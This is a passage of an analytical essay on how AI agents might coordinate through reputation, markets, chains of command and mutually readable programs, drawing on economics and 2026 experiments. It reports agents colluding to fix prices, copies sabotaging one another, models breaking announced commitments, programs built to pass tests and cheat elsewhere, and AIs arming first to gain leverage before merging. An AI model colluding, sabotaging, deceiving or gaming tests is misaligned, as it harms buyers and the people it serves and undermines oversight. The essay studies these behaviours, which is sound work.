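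Reputation also requires people or agents to know whom to blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new connection uses a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

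The three scholars distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need in such a case. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that a penalty can deter the agent itself. They think human liability is not enough because even careful owners cannot predict or watch everything their agents do.

They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the AI managers could give other AIs limited permission to use that certificate. Since the company would hold the money and computing power its managers needed, they would have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. Companies that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. A reputation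 could then belong to the company and survive however often its AIs were copied, much as a law firm's reputation survives when its partners retire.

This is a promising answer to the problem of copies, but it gives the state a large role. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough and that the law would have to require adoption. Courts would have to recognise the certificates and seize the assets of companies that broke the rules. An owner could presumably also found many A-corps, so other agents would need to see which ones had the same owner.

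Other proposals from 2026 address parts of this problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) combines a cryptographic identity, a record of who is liable for the agent, and "fingerprints" of its algorithm and behaviour. The fingerprints could reveal that an owner had swapped the model, though honest upgrades would presumably change them too. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, examines a compromise for human internet users, who would keep their real names private but could not abandon a damaged reputation. None of these schemes yet binds agents in general. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), an agent can still create others without registering them or recording on whose authority they act, and the person legally responsible may not know that they exist.

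### Reputation against contracts and mediators

Language models do not always cooperate, even when an accurate reputation system gives them good reason to. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games, the first of which was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. In a public goods game, three players chose whether to contribute to a common pot. In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a price, and the lower bidder gained at the other's expense.

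The researchers then added four ways of supporting cooperation. Under repetition, players kept the same partners. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see what the others had done recently. Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them according to a plan everyone knew in advance. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use.

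The table gives average scores, where 0% is the payoff if every agent cheats and 100% is the payoff if every agent fully cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most points.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
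| Reputation, with partners' own actions only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repeated interaction between the same partners worked well without an enforcer, and competition between models improved the results further. This supports Wentworth's view for lasting partnerships. But reputation among changing partners, which is closer to what a very large market would need, did much worse.

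A lack of incentives does not explain this. The chance of another round was 80%, and partners could see the previous three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheated would gain 1 but lose at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average if its next three partners punished it. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that reputation can sustain full cooperation in these games if another round is likely enough and players can see enough of the past.

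The models used the records badly. They cheated 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just cheated, which is sensible, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so honest behaviour earned no reward. Scores fell when the models were given information about a partner's earlier partners, possibly because they handle long histories poorly. This information should have helped, because a model can use it to tell an agent that cheated an honest partner from one that was punishing a cheat.

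More capable models may well overcome this weakness, and the newest models in the test are about a year old. But the test was too easy in one way, because every record was true and no agent could change its name. Even a model that used records perfectly would have trouble with the ratings on ERC-8004.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared similar arrangements in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods but gained only from consuming the other two. Making a unit reduced an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming one raised it by 3. Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours, and either side could take the other's goods without delivering its own. After every 50 of the 200 rounds, the researchers added agents that always cheated, until there were 16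 alongside the 18 honest ones.

| What the researchers added | Average total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| The ability to drop and choose neighbours | 1,352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Nothing beyond messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| A public reputation score | 1,105 |
| A complaints court that charges a fee | 852 |
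| Paying to punish others anonymously | 685 |

Contracts, which did best in *CoopEval*, did worse here than messages alone. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and broke 21% of those that came due. They made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. Ng and Shen attribute this to a slow procedure that gave honest agents little in return. The mediator required a single action and charged nothing.

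The public score did slightly worse than messages alone, but this comparison is only weak evidence about reputation in general. Agents had reputations even without the score, because each one remembered its dealings with every partner and could warn the whole market about a cheat. In the second-best arrangement, agents could see public scores and also stop trading with anyone who had a bad one. A score may help more when agents can act on it, as the Maghribi traders acted on reputation by refusing to hire a cheat.

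These rankings are also uncertain because the researchers ran each arrangement only once. In later runs with the mediator, they replaced the simple cheats with ones controlled by DeepSeek-V3 and tried six sets of instructions. The first set was meant to lower honest agents' gains but raised them by 14%, while the most harmful set lowered them by 13%. If instructions meant to lower gains can raise them by 14%, the 9% gap between the public score and messages alone could easily be chance. The mediator's 29% lead over messages alone is more convincing.

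The most harmful cheats cited real trades from the public record and added claims about motives that nobody could check, for example that an agent was saving its best offers for someone else. Better record-keeping would not prevent this. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents traded with one another 28.5% less than in the run with simple cheats.

Private punishment did worst. An agent could spend 1 to make another lose 3, and Ng and Shen say that agents left this expense to others. That is a well-known weakness of norms, because everyone benefits from punishment but only the punisher pays. It cannot fully explain the result, since a market where nobody punished anyone should have done about as well as the one with messages alone. The much lower total suggests that agents spent a good deal on punishment or punished some honest agents.

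### Who carries out the contract?

The best results in both experiments depended on an enforcer the researchers built into the game. When players in *CoopEval* agreed on a contract, the program running the game transferred the points. In Ng and Shen's market, the program delivered the goods in every trade that both sides handed to the mediator. Agents could not hide their goods, bribe the mediator or seize control of the program. Outside a simulation, an enforcer such as a court, a bank or the owner of a trading platform has to do this work, unless the agreement can enforce itself. Success with contracts and mediators is therefore not evidence that agents can manage without an enforcer.

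It is better evidence for Wentworth's fallback position, the minimal state. The mediator carried out only the trades that agents chose to give it, on terms they had voted for. It issued no orders and punished nobody. Agents used it for 58% of their trades, and there was no cheating in the other 42%. Ng and Shen think the option of going to the mediator was enough to deter cheating, but agents may also have saved their direct trades for partners they already trusted.

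## Would markets replace chains of command among AI agents?

Even if a minimal state kept the peace, agents would still need a way to decide who does which job. They could buy and sell the work, or some could give orders to the rest. Wentworth expects highly capable agents to rely mostly on markets because he thinks markets handle information far better than managers do.

### Prices and orders

A chief executive can follow only part of what happens in a company. People lower down may see how two departments could help each other, but they often lack the full facts or a reason to act, so decisions build up waiting for a few people at the top. Wentworth thinks this happens in almost any company above a very small size. In a market, each buyer and seller needs to know only its own business and the going price.

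The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), against the idea that a central planner could run an economy. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

AI agents that compete for computing time could adjust in the same way. Suppose a data centre has 100 hours to sell. One agent has 40 hours of work worth $9 an hour to it, a second has 30 hours worth $5, and a third has 30 hours worth $3. At any price up to $3, all three can buy the hours they want. If a fault cuts the supply to 60 hours, the price rises to $5, so the first agent keeps its 40 hours, the second gets 20 and the third waits. No other division of the 60 hours would be worth more. A manager could make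 the same division only by asking each agent how urgent its work was, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. The market discourages exaggeration because an agent that claims more hours has to pay $5 for each one, even if its work is worth less.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a system with a limited number of job slots and had neither a price nor a manager to allocate them. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A small fee for each request would probably have prevented this, but so would a simple limit on requests.

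Wentworth says his argument applies only when the work divides into standard parts that a buyer can check. A publisher can buy paper by the tonne, but would struggle to buy the middle chapters of a novel from the lowest bidder. He may exaggerate how badly command works on a large scale. Walmart employs about two million people, and managers tell most of them what to do each day instead of relying on prices.

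### Why firms exist

Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so many people work for bosses instead of selling their work job by job. Using a market takes time and money, because people have to find out prices, negotiate and write a contract for each job. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so a firm grows only until managing one more task would cost as much as paying an outsider to do it.

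Suppose each outside deal costs a firm $10 in searching and haggling. Managing the first task itself costs 10 cents, the second 20 cents, and so on. The hundredth task costs $10 to manage, so the firm does 100 tasks itself and buys the rest.

| Effect of AI | Cost of an outside deal | Cost of managing the first task | Tasks done inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 10 cents | 100 |
| Deals become 10 times cheaper | $1 | 10 cents | 10 |
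| Management also becomes 10 times cheaper | $1 | 1 cent | 100 |
| Management becomes 100 times cheaper | $1 | 0.1 cents | 1,000 |

In the last row, the firm is ten times its original size even though markets have become much cheaper to use. Wentworth's prediction therefore holds only if AI lowers the cost of dealing by more than the cost of managing.

AI should make trading much easier. An agent can compare thousands of offers, or haggle over a $5 sale that would not be worth a person's time. Agents can also bid for work inside a team. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which each agent estimates how well it would do a task and the best bid wins, so nobody has to assign the work. But language models tend to overrate themselves, so the guide recommends that bids also reflect an agent's past success.

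Agents who bargain would miss some gains from trade however intelligent they were. For example, a seller's lowest acceptable price and a buyer's highest price might each be equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. Each agent knows only its own limit and can gain by misstating it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can make such a pair trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Under the best possible rules, they trade only if the buyer values it at least $25 more, and on average they miss about 16% of the possible gains.

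The loss shrinks quickly when many buyers and sellers trade the same good, which is one reason markets suit standard products. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys how trading rules have changed and finds that each new technology has shifted the main constraint on markets without removing such impossibility results. In Aldridge's view, the technical standards for commerce between agents still lack one layer, allocation, which determines who gets a scarce good.

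Command has at least as much to gain from AI, because managers' scarcest resource is attention. If each manager can direct five others, an organisation of a million agents needs nine layers below the top. If each can direct a hundred, it needs only three. If every layer passes on 90% of what matters, about 39% survives nine layers, compared with 73% for three.

Managers of AI agents may also have less trouble with incentives. Human employees hide mistakes and protect their departments, and this is half of Wentworth's case for prices. Copies of one model that work for one owner have less reason to do so, provided that their instructions agree. (In the same set of Anthropic experiments, copies with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another's work on a shared program.)

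Anthropic points out two further differences between agents and people. For an agent, passing on the background to a task takes about as much work as doing the task. That should favour prices, which are very short messages, over long reports to a manager. But an owner can copy an agent or give it a new job at will, so a firm that needs another worker can make one instead of hiring one on the market.

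Hayek's argument partly depends on human limits. He stressed that people have knowledge of their particular time and place, such as which machine is idle, that they cannot easily send to a planner. Much of what an AI agent knows is already in files that a planner could copy. But the planner would have to predict an economy full of agents about as complicated as itself. It is hard to say whether coordination through markets or through chains of command will improve faster, and the answer may well differ by industry.

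### One mind and many copies

Wentworth has a further reason to doubt that AIs will form large chains of command. He remarks that an AI able to keep track of everything would need no other agents. Unlike a person, such an AI would not be limited in how many tasks it could carry out at once.

Developers nevertheless build AI systems with subordinates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Brings Redesigned Claude Projects to Team and Enterprise Plans* (November 2026) describes a product in which the user gives an objective to a "coordinator" conversation and Claude divides the work among parallel threads.

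Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and gives each subagent an objective, a format for its answer and a boundary to its task. The subagents search at the same time and send back condensed findings, which the lead agent combines. On the company's internal test, Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. For example, the team correctly identified all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

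Much of the gain came from doing more work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) as a single agent. But one agent often could not have used that many tokens well, because models get worse at handling very long texts. Separate copies can each concentrate on a short text, and they finish sooner. So an AI that can do every part of a job may still need copies of itself, which Wentworth's argument does not account for.

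He could reply that these copies are more like extra hands than subordinates, which seems fair for a simple search. But the lead agent has some of the problems he attributes to chief executives. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions, or gave such vague instructions that two subagents did the same research. The lead agent also had to wait for its slowest subagent before continuing.

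Epoch AI expected developers to reduce such problems by training models to coordinate, instead of writing out each agent's role by hand. It was much less certain about agents from different developers with competing interests. Markets are most useful between those agents, because an owner can tell its own copies what to do without a market.

### Teams with and without a manager

Several experiments have compared managed teams with less hierarchical ones. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools and a matched computing budget for every arrangement. In centralised teams, a lead agent divided the work and combined the results. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated until they agreed. The table compares the teams' average scores on four of the tasks with those of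 a single agent.

| Task | Team with a lead agent | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered far more than who was in charge. Several agents can study a company's finances at the same time, for example with some reading its official filings and others reading the news about it. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then moves the materials, then crafts the object, so dividing the steps among several agents only adds messages. Wentworth's condition that work must divide cleanly therefore seems to apply to teams under a manager as well as to markets.

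A lead agent did help contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked without consulting one another and 4.4 times when they worked under a lead agent. But those figures measure extra work, and teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the effect of giving a manager one power, the right to reject work. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. In one version, each team's manager could send work back up to twice, while in the other it could only comment. Five models then graded the reports. On a scale of 1 to 5, reports scored 4.62 for usefulness when the manager could reject work and 4.72 when it could not. Letting the manager reject work also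 increased token use by 51.5%.

The first drafts in both versions were about equally good, so the difference in quality arose during revision. Writers who had to revise usually kept most of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". The evidence for the difference in quality is weaker than the evidence for the extra cost, because the gap was only a tenth of a point and two human readers who compared some of the reports preferred the flat team's version in only 21 of 39 choices.

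Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to reject work only when it can check that work. This is very close to Wentworth's condition for markets. It weakens his comparison because a buyer who cannot judge a report is no better off than a manager who cannot. Their experiment did not test whether rejection helps when the manager can check the work, since nearly every report already had the checkable facts right.

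The manager in this experiment could not punish anyone, yet the writers followed its instructions. The team had no dominance by tailcalled's definition, which requires a threat. Wentworth's definition fits somewhat better, because training that rewards models for following instructions may have given them something like an instinct to yield, which he expected capable agents to lack.

Other evidence supports his view that more capable agents need less direction. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran 25,000 tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best teams worked in a fixed order but let each agent choose its own role. They did 14% better than teams with central coordination and 44% better than teams with no imposed structure. For models below a certain level of ability, a rigid structure worked better than freedom, but *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*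 (2026) reports that elaborate team designs brought no benefit when the underlying model was not capable enough. Even Dochkina's best teams worked in an order that the agents had not chosen, and hierarchies also formed spontaneously in her experiments.

Anthropic tried command on a larger scale by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a web-based fantasy game. Each group had a forum, a shared store of code and 12 hours. Some groups were told only in general terms to form teams, and others were given a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers. In a third version, one agent was the CEO, and the others had to take assignments from it.

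Naming a CEO made little difference, but this is weak evidence against chains of command. The games were bad under all three sets of instructions, with confusing controls and a pace that did not suit human players, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit from better management.

The choice of model had a much clearer effect. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few became part of the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the same files and still combined most of their changes.

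Agents did better without a manager when their work was easier to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They checked one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones counted. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million.

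Most of this advantage disappears in a fairer comparison, because roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas that the independent agents had to search. Within those areas, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The freedom to look elsewhere was still useful, and the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. Members of the group specialised and built their own tools, though nobody paid them or assigned them a role. So agents can divide up work without prices or a manager, at least when one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work.

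Discussion is a less reliable way to pool what different agents know. In another of the experiments, groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so centralising the information solved this small version of Hayek's problem. The experiment did not include a market, which might also have done better than discussion because an agent could have profited from private knowledge.

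### When agents set the prices

None of these teams used prices. When Anthropic put Claude agents in a simple market, the agents quickly formed a cartel. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they could buy wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price is close to 10. When the agents had a private channel, they openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still colluded by copying one another's public prices to the penny.

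This can be a sensible choice for each seller. If four sellers charge 20 and share sales of 100 units equally, each earns 250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 takes all the sales and earns 900 that round, but if the others then drop their prices to 10, nobody earns anything from then on. A seller that expects more than a few further rounds therefore does better by keeping its price at 20.

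Collusion damages the main advantage that Wentworth claims for markets. At a price of 20, buyers economise as though the product cost twice as much to supply as it does. His minimal state would not help the buyers, and might enforce the sellers' agreement. A cartel would be harder to maintain if there were thousands of sellers or if new ones could enter the market. But agents running the same model tend to make the same choices, which may let them collude in larger numbers than people could.

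Agents can also bargain successfully over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents posted offers and haggled in ordinary language without consulting them again. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In the version where employees exchanged the actual goods afterwards, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

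Anthropic secretly ran the market three more times. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent in another run sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

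People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard brought no clear benefit. But the participants were colleagues trading household goods, and people might watch their agents more closely when buying a house.

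Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. When an agent and its owner separately ranked ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, so Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge remained between each person and their agent. The choice of model again affected bargaining more than the instructions did.

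### Rank by wealth

Markets would probably do more to change what rank depends on than to abolish rank. On Wentworth's own account, a trader's position in an efficient market is determined by a budget, and budgets can be very unequal. A better agent can widen the gap every year. Someone whose agent earns 10% a year on $1,000 will have about $117,000 after fifty years, while someone whose agent earns 5% will have about $11,500. The richer person can then afford the better agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets among AI agents could make inequality worse and suggests auctions as one way to allocate resources more fairly.

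Being poor in a market is still different from being low in a dominance hierarchy. Someone who refuses a bad offer is no worse off, whereas someone who refuses a robber may get hurt. In *Project Deal*, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from buyers using Haiku and $18.63 from buyers using Opus. A Haiku user who paid the higher price for a lamp worth $30 to her would still gain $5.82. If she noticed that she needed a better model, she could also switch to one, whereas a weak hen has no comparable way to become stronger.

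This protection depends on agents being able to go elsewhere, which they could not do if they all relied on one power station. Money can also buy weapons, as Tailcalled points out, so rank by wealth stays separate from rank by force only while nobody is rich enough to buy or defeat the enforcer that protects everyone's property.

Chains of command would also survive inside whatever organisations did the trading. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. Coase's theory allows for this mixture of orders inside each platform and bargaining outside. Most agents would then have a superior, even if the economy looked like a market from the outside.

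## Could AI agents bind themselves without a ruler?

Many agreements that would benefit everyone fail because the parties can't rely on them. In Fearon's account, states fought because the side about to become stronger could not commit to keeping a deal, and the rebels could not count on their own compensation fund. Contracts and mediators worked well in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but only because the program running the game carried them out. AI agents may have another option because they are software, and one program can read another's code before dealing with it.

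A promise alone would not be enough to bind AI agents. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six kinds of one-off game with three to five players. Each model saw a public announcement of what every player would do, itself included, and then chose its move in private. The models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of cases, mostly without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models were not breaking commitments they had made themselves.

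### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how reading could take the place of trust. Take a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for cheating, and 3 against 0 if only one cheats). Instead of choosing a move, each player hands in a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other. Suppose both players hand in this one:

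If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player hands in anything else, the texts differ, the other program cheats, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing, so cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and have no reputations to protect. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium, so each player still has to expect the other to hand in the program that checks for a match.

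The same method can support very unequal bargains. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, if the programs made one player cooperate every time and the other only 60% of the time, the first would average 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player would still lose by withdrawing, because the other program would then cheat and leave it with 1.

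Comparing programs' texts is a fragile test for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two programs that use this test will cheat each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead presents a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

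When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The code of the two programs is enough to prove this conditional. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of the statement exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

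*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler method. Its program cooperates in a small share of cases, say 5%, without checking what the other program would do. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its simulated move. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages about 20 levels. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it. A program that always cheats would average 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against Oesterheld's program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that simulation also works on large neural networks, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about them.

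### Is the program on show the one that runs?

These results assume that agents can understand each other's programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, observe that a neural network consists of millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. They propose that agents act through ordinary code, which language models can read. An agent could write a short program to act for it in a single deal, though this would suit a loan better than a long partnership with many unforeseen events.

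Each side also needs proof that the program it has read is the one that will run. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes chips with a sealed area that can prove to outsiders which code is running inside. Using the sealed area on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows computation by no more than about 7%. But researchers have found ways to attack such chips, for instance by timing how they use memory, and users also have to trust the manufacturer.

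The proof is worthless if either side can swap its program later. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a player can always replace the program it shows with one that looks the same to its opponent but makes any move the player likes. The opponent's response then cannot depend on what the player really does. If this holds for both players, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both cheat. Testing a program in advance does not help if its owner can write one that behaves well in tests and cheats elsewhere. In their simulations, cooperation increased as the programs had more information about each other.

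Even a perfectly transparent program can commit only what it controls. It can commit money in an account that nobody else can touch, but not a factory whose owner can turn off the electricity. Tennenholtz also assumes a computer that runs both programs. Whoever controls that computer could have a good deal of power over both sides, unless many parties run it together, as with a blockchain.

### Tests with language models

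Early programs made little use of their opponents' code. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the top three finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored it and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

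Random mistakes at that rate would not ruin cooperation. If agents misjudged 12% of the programs they met, a cheat would average 1.24 in the single-round game, while two conditional cooperators would average 1.88 each. But a cheat could exploit mistakes deliberately by testing many programs on a language model and submitting one that the model wrongly judges to be cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other, then rewrite them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's latest version. They told some agents to cooperate, some to deceive and some simply to maximise their score. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where more successful types spread, either cooperators or deceivers could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The score-maximisers always took over in a second game,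 where players on a grid could take each other's coins.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had behaved, so the experiment came to resemble an ordinary long-term partnership. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about strangers who meet once. It also involved only two players at a time, each of whom could see the other's real code.

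Glass tested strategies written as descriptions instead of code. One player, the dictator, could share 60 equally or take it all, and the other had no say. Nine strategies each played both roles against every strategy, including themselves, and a language model decided what each description implied. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it, and scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything came last with 40.4.

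That result depends on everyone spending half the time in the weaker role. Glass introduces the game with an advanced species meeting a much less advanced one, but the advanced species might never need the other's generosity. If one side were always the dictator and nobody else were watching, it would do best by taking everything.

Agents may also cooperate because they expect to think alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When told nothing about similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, almost always cheated. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models went from always cheating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and completed the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always cheated, and Claude Haiku 4.5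 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

Some models treated the score as the chance, s, that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 2s and cheating is worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is more than 75%. One reader thought Wentworth had this kind of unconventional decision theory in mind. Its critics reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so cheating is still worth 1 more whatever the other does. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, so a dissimilar agent could mislead them by claiming to be similar and then cheat. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

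### Merging into one agent

Agents could also stop having separate interests. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but managers and staff may pursue their own aims. Dai thought this drawback might be smaller for AIs, which could create a third AI to serve both their goals. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicts that AIs will coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging in this way.

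Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make a similar suggestion in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AIs might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also build a successor together where both could watch, hand over their resources to it a little at a time so that neither gained much by stopping halfway, and then shut down.

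This would solve Fearon's commitment problem. In the earlier example, a successor built to spend $65 of each year's $100 on B's aims would keep doing so, because there would no longer be a separate A with a reason to stop.

The two AIs would still have to settle their shares, which would probably reflect what each could get by fighting. In the earlier example, the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning a $100 prize, and war costs each side $20. War is therefore worth $70 to the stronger AI and −$10 to the weaker one. Merging saves the $40 that war would cost them. If they split that saving equally, the stronger AI's aims get $90 and the weaker one's get $10. If the stronger AI finds a way to raise its opponent's cost of war to $40, the same rule gives its aims the whole $100. It gains this from the threat alone, so AIs that expect to merge have a reason to arm first.

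Combining two sets of goals is also difficult, because the weight given to each AI's goals may not match the share of resources they receive. A successor with $100 to spend might maximise a weighted sum, with 90% of the weight on one AI's goals and 10% on the other's. If every dollar adds the same amount to either AI's satisfaction, the successor will spend all $100 on the first AI's goals, because each dollar counts for nine times as much there. If each AI's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it gets, the successor will split the money 90 to 10. To get that split in other cases, the two AIs would have to write it into the successor's design.

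### How cheap can coordination become?

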